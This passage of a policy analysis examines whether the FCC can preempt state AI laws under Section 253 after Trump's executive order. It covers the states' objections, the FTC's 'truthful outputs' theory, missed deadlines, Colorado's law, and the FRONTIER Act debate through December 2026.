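The argument about **cost and delay** was Carr's own, and he made it about antennas long before he applied it to AI. His launch speech called delay "an unappreciated economic and social cost". The inquiry included some evidence that permits are a problem. In a study for the Fiber Broadband Association, 283 small and mid-sized network operators ranked getting permits among their top three concerns. The FCC also credited its 2018 reforms with encouraging investment, though a group of local governments had told it to check whether companies ever did the construction they promised that year. Even if Carr is right about permits, none of this evidence concerns AI laws.

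The complaint about a patchwork of state AI laws came mainly from the White House and its allies in Congress. In the order, Trump objected to "50 different regulatory regimes" that make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. Senator Ted Cruz had warned of "contradictory" state rules at the Politico summit. Carr made a similar point in his statement on the inquiry, but about construction permits, saying builders faced "different timelines, different personnel, and different requirements". Differing state laws are a real problem for AI companies that sell across the country. That is a reason to have one national standard, but the standard could be strict rather than "minimally burdensome", as Trump wanted.

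Carr and the White House both cited competition with China as a reason to override state AI laws. Carr had written about Chinese ambitions in AI in his Project 2025 chapter. At the summit, he, Cruz and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan criticized California's AI rules and warned that they could weaken the American position in the race with China, according to Akin's *Politico AI/Tech Summit* (2025). Trump told an investment forum in November that overriding state rules was essential to beating China, as Miller reported. The argument explains their urgency, but it doesn't show which state laws slow American companies down, or by how much.

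Carr repeated the White House's claim about ideological bias. His December 12 statement followed the order closely, including its promises on children, censorship, copyright and communities. The order's main example was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which, Trump argued, "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid treating protected groups differently. On this view, if a lender's model rejects applicants from one group more often than others, adjusting the model to reduce the gap makes it give answers the data do not support.

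The White House built a legal argument on that claim. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, so a state that requires a company to alter a model's "truthful outputs" might be requiring deception, in which case federal law would override the state's. The order contained no example of this, and the argument depends on the original output being true. A lending model's predictions may be wrong or rest on poor data, and correcting them could make the results more accurate. Carr's statement did not use the phrase "truthful outputs", and the order assigned that argument to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the ban.

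## Whether the FCC can override state AI laws, and what happened by December 2026

Carr's idea and Trump's order call for different legal powers. The FCC can override a state AI law under Section 253 only if it shows that the law stops someone from providing telecommunications service. Setting a national disclosure standard for AI models would require authority over the companies that build them. The FCC has a plausible claim to the Section 253 power in a few unusual cases, but a very weak claim to authority over AI companies. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that it had used either power against a state AI law.

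### The case for FCC power

Congress expressly overrode state law in Section 253, so the FCC does not have to infer the power to do so from a broader purpose. The ban covers any state or local "legal requirement" that prohibits telecommunications service, whatever its subject. It can apply to a city's permits for digging up streets, for example, even though the FCC does not regulate streets. By the same logic, a state AI law could violate Section 253 even though the FCC does not regulate AI.

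Industry groups tried to supply facts for this argument in November 2025, when they answered the FCC's inquiry on wireline networks. The US Chamber of Commerce pointed to AI used for "network management and optimization" and for "self-healing", where a network detects faults and repairs or routes around them. INCOMPAS, a trade association for telecommunications and internet companies, listed call routing, fraud detection, customer service and tools for disabled users. INCOMPAS wanted the FCC to look "beyond physical construction" at restrictions on AI. These quotations come from the California Attorney General's *Reply Comments of the States* (2025), a December 17 filing in which 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed the two groups. The signers included the Republican attorneys general of Tennessee and Utah.

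If carriers depend on AI to keep calls moving, a state that restricts AI could also restrict phone service. Broadband no longer counts as a telecommunications service, but the FCC can partly address that problem because many networks carry both phone calls and internet traffic, and it can preempt state rules that obstruct a shared network. Public Knowledge noted that the inquiry asked how much the two kinds of service are mixed.

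### Objections to using Section 253

The states replied that AI is an information service, which is how courts already classify websites and apps. The states then cited *Mozilla v. FCC*, a 2019 federal appeals court decision, for the rule that the FCC cannot preempt state law in an area it has no authority to regulate.

That case grew out of a decision Carr supported. In December 2017 the FCC voted to give up most of its authority over broadband and to stop states from writing their own rules for internet providers. The court allowed the first but not the second. It held, in effect, that a federal policy of not regulating an industry does not give an agency the power to stop states from regulating it. Public Knowledge, which called this "my favorite irony", had warned the FCC about it since 2010.

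The states are right about what AI is, but *Mozilla* does not fully settle the Section 253 question. In that case, the FCC tried to derive a power to preempt from its own authority and policy. Section 253 is a ban that Congress wrote, and whether it applies depends on how a state law affects telecommunications service, whether or not the FCC could regulate the same activity itself.

The states had a better argument about effects. Under a 1997 FCC decision, a state rule violates Section 253 if it would "materially inhibit or limit" a company's ability to compete. In 2008, a federal appeals court held in a case between Sprint and San Diego County that the possibility of a prohibition is not enough. The FCC's notice did not identify any AI law with that effect, and the passages the states quoted from industry filings show only that carriers use AI. A law that only makes AI more expensive would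 rarely violate Section 253, because if any added cost were enough, carriers could use the section to escape minimum wage laws.

Public Knowledge added that AI is "one step further removed" from the FCC's authority than broadband. Carr already has to find a telecommunications service somewhere on a network to protect broadband construction, and an AI company usually just sends its product over that network. Public Knowledge also suggested that online AI might not be an information service, since the law defines one as working "via telecommunications" and broadband has lost that label. This would not help the FCC even if it were right, and it is doubtful because broadband still involves transmitting data, even if the law doesn't class it as a telecommunications service.

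The states also objected that the FCC had not defined AI. In the inquiry, the FCC suggested that it could declare a "category" of state laws inconsistent with Section 253, and the states argued that nobody could respond properly without knowing which category it meant. They warned that the FCC might even stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer whose AI-written brief cited invented cases. That example is far-fetched, since the FCC asked only about laws that prohibit wireline service. But a ruling against "laws limiting AI" in general could block rules on deepfakes, rent-setting software and scams, all of which the states listed, even with no evidence that those rules affect a phone network.

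Finally, the states invoked two rules courts use to interpret statutes. One requires Congress to speak very clearly before a court will let federal law upset the usual balance between the federal government and the states. The other, the major questions doctrine, requires an agency to have clear authorization before it decides an issue of great economic or political importance. In 1996, Congress wrote clearly about telephone competition in Section 253 but wrote nothing about AI, so these rules would count heavily against a broad order and much less against a narrow one.

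### Two laws under Section 253

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the center-right think tank AEI, groups it with similar laws in New York and Illinois and calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point". To preempt SB 53, the FCC would first have to identify a telecommunications service that the law prevents someone from providing. A developer that publishes a safety framework is not offering phone service. A phone company that buys the developer's model could still use it, connect calls and compete for customers, even if compliance made the model slightly more expensive.

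The FCC's case would therefore fail before anyone reached the exceptions in Section 253. If the exceptions did come up, California could argue that its law protects public safety and treats competing phone companies alike.

If a state banned AI in the management of telephone networks, classification would not be in dispute, because phone calls are a telecommunications service. The ban would apply to the carriers themselves and to the systems they use to provide that service. The carriers would still need evidence that the ban materially inhibited them. A company that could easily go back to older software might struggle to show this, while one that faced frequent outages or had to abandon plans to enter the state would have a good case.

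The state could argue that AI might misroute emergency calls, but the exceptions protect only requirements that are "necessary" for purposes such as public safety. A complete ban would be hard to defend if testing or human supervision could prevent this. If the ban did not qualify for an exception, the FCC would have to preempt it, but only as far as needed to end the violation. The FCC could not use the case to strike down the state's rules on AI in hiring or health care.

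### The national disclosure standard

Nothing in Section 253 lets the FCC tell AI developers what to disclose, so it cannot support the disclosure standard in Trump's order.

The FCC could try to rely on its ancillary authority, meaning power implied from the duties Congress gave it. It has used this authority to preempt state regulation of internet phone calls without ever classifying them as a telecommunications service. But courts have required that any use of this authority help the FCC carry out a specific duty. Public Knowledge cited a case brought by the American Library Association, in which an appeals court held that the FCC could not require televisions to contain copy protection, because its authority covered the broadcast but not what a device did with the program afterwards. An AI model produces its answer before a network transmits it, so a disclosure rule for models would face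 much the same problem.

Other parts of communications law give the FCC little more authority. The FCC can forbid unreasonable practices, but only in telecommunications services, and its broad powers over wireless concern the use of the airwaves. A separate provision directs it to encourage the spread of broadband, but under Carr's former boss, Ajit Pai, the FCC decided that this provision states a policy and grants no power. Carr could reverse that reading, but he would have to persuade a court that no longer defers to the agency, and then show how reports about AI models relate to expanding broadband access.

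The order does not give the FCC the power to override state AI laws, because a president can direct an agency to use its existing powers but cannot give it new ones. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this argument within days of the signing. "The president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws," he wrote, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

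### Carr's 2024 and 2025 readings of FCC authority

In his 2024 dissent, Carr argued that the FCC could not expand its few specific powers over candidate ads by appealing to the public interest. Read the same way, Section 253 would let the FCC preempt a state's ban on AI in phone networks and very little else. But in 2025 Carr talked about using the section to protect "modern infrastructure" in general.

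Carr has a reasonable defense. Section 253 expressly tells the FCC to preempt, whereas the FCC had based its labeling plan mainly on a general power. He also committed only to asking questions about state AI laws, while the 2024 commission had proposed a rule. But that commission had also asked whether it had the authority, and Carr did not accept that as an excuse.

The defense does not work for the disclosure standard. In 2024 Carr opposed an AI disclosure rule for broadcasters because Congress had not authorized it. The order had him consider one for software developers, which Congress had not authorized either. If anything, the broadcaster rule had the better legal basis, since the FCC licenses broadcasters but not software developers, and it already makes stations disclose who pays for political ads. Carr has promised to keep an open mind, so he could still conclude that the FCC cannot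 write the standard, and his reasoning from 2024 supports that conclusion.

### The order's missed deadlines

In April 2026, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported that the Commerce Department had missed its March 11 deadline to list "onerous" state AI laws. That list would start the FCC's 90-day period. Commerce had also not set the conditions it was supposed to attach to broadband funding, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had missed its deadline for a statement on AI and consumer protection. Commerce and the FCC did not answer Axios' questions.

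AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* gives March 11 as the list's publication date, but this appears to be an error. On June 22, Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, wrote on the Washington Legal Foundation's blog that the list was still missing and that the delay had left the FCC "in limbo" (WLF, 2026).

So the FCC had not missed a deadline of its own by then. It can open an inquiry at any time, so Carr did not have to wait for Commerce, but without the list he would have had to guess which state laws the administration wanted to displace. The FCC does not appear to have opened the proceeding by the end of November. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast, which covers the agency closely, reviewed the year's main federal attempts to override state AI laws. It listed an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed FTC statement, but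 no FCC proceeding. This evidence is indirect, but an FCC proceeding would have been an obvious thing to include.

The broadband money was also held up. *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026) reported that about $21 billion remained in the federal broadband construction program in September. The order threatened to deny states with "onerous" AI laws the part that they could spend on things other than building networks. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that senators from both parties were still asking Commerce on September 30 how states could use that part.

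The threat influenced state policy even without formal conditions. Louisiana legislators halted several AI bills after the White House warned that the state could lose broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding*. The administration did not have to prove in court that federal law overrode state law.

### What became of the FCC inquiry

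The FCC did act on its wireline inquiry on June 25, 2026, when all three commissioners approved a notice of proposed rulemaking. The FCC (2026) said the notice would keep "bad actors" among state and local governments from imposing excessive delays and fees. Law360's *FCC Considering 120-Day Deadline For Permit Approvals* described the draft's main idea, which was that if a state or city did not decide on an application within four months, the FCC would presume that it had effectively prohibited service. Carr's statement opened with his usual themes of airwaves and permits.

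In the final notice, the FCC dropped the draft's plan to let its staff decide new kinds of preemption disputes under Section 253, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Any new legal theory about AI laws would therefore go to the commissioners. The public had until November 5 to file replies.

A cable industry group argued that the FCC could use the rulemaking on permits to also stop states from regulating broadband prices, according to Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs*. That claim faces the same obstacle as a broad claim of authority over AI, because broadband is an information service.

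Carr moved faster on telephone networks than on AI. Neenan (2026), in *FCC Circulating Order to Preempt California Copper Retirement Rules*, reported that in October he prepared an order to override California's rules on retiring old copper networks. AT&T had asked for the order in May, after the FCC invited companies to name state rules that got in their way. State regulators and consumer advocates opposed the request. AT&T was complaining about a particular state's rules and their effect on a telephone network, while the FCC had pointed to neither in its questions about AI.

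### The FTC and the courts

On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2-0 to seek comment on its overdue policy statement. Under the proposal, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" to the extent it conflicted with federal regulation. This was the White House's argument about "truthful outputs". EPIC replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". A policy statement sets out an agency's view and does not bind courts. In late November, Broadband Breakfast still described this one as proposed.

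The FTC's proposal also targeted a law that Colorado had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notices to consumers, which EPIC criticized for removing important safety and testing requirements.

The Justice Department had helped bring that about. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on April 9, and the department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. In a WLF publication, Jung called this the department's first win, which is fair as a practical matter. But Colorado rewrote the law before any court ruled on the suits, so they set no precedent that the FCC or FTC could use.

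The department may also argue that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce. Public Knowledge was skeptical of that theory before the order. The Supreme Court has rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it affects business elsewhere, and it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel conditions, even if the pigs were raised in other states.

### The states and Congress

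States kept passing AI laws. By June, they had retreated from some of their broadest proposals but were adopting narrower rules on chatbots and children, AI in employment and catastrophic risks, according to Levy's (2026) Associated Press story, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, described interest from both parties. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represents technology companies and wants a single national standard.

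Only Congress can clearly override state AI laws. Jung, who favors federal preemption, agreed with EPIC on that point and thought the administration had come to agree too. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. The White House tried again in March 2026, sending Congress a framework for a law that would override state AI laws that impose "undue" burdens.

The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI. Congress has the authority to set these limits on states, which the FCC almost certainly lacks under its present powers.

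Supporters and critics were still arguing over the bill in December. At a Washington conference on December 1, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, attacked its three-year limit on state rules. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Fiefia had withdrawn his own AI safety bill earlier in the year and planned to bring it back. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, warned that conflicting state rules could drive small companies out of some states, citing laws that require websites to check users' ages but restrict the data they can use to do so. Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections.

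Trahan had already moved toward Butler's position. On November 19 she proposed changing the bill to set a minimum standard and leave stricter state laws in place. Democrats were due to take control of the House in January 2027, and Congress had not passed a comprehensive federal AI law.
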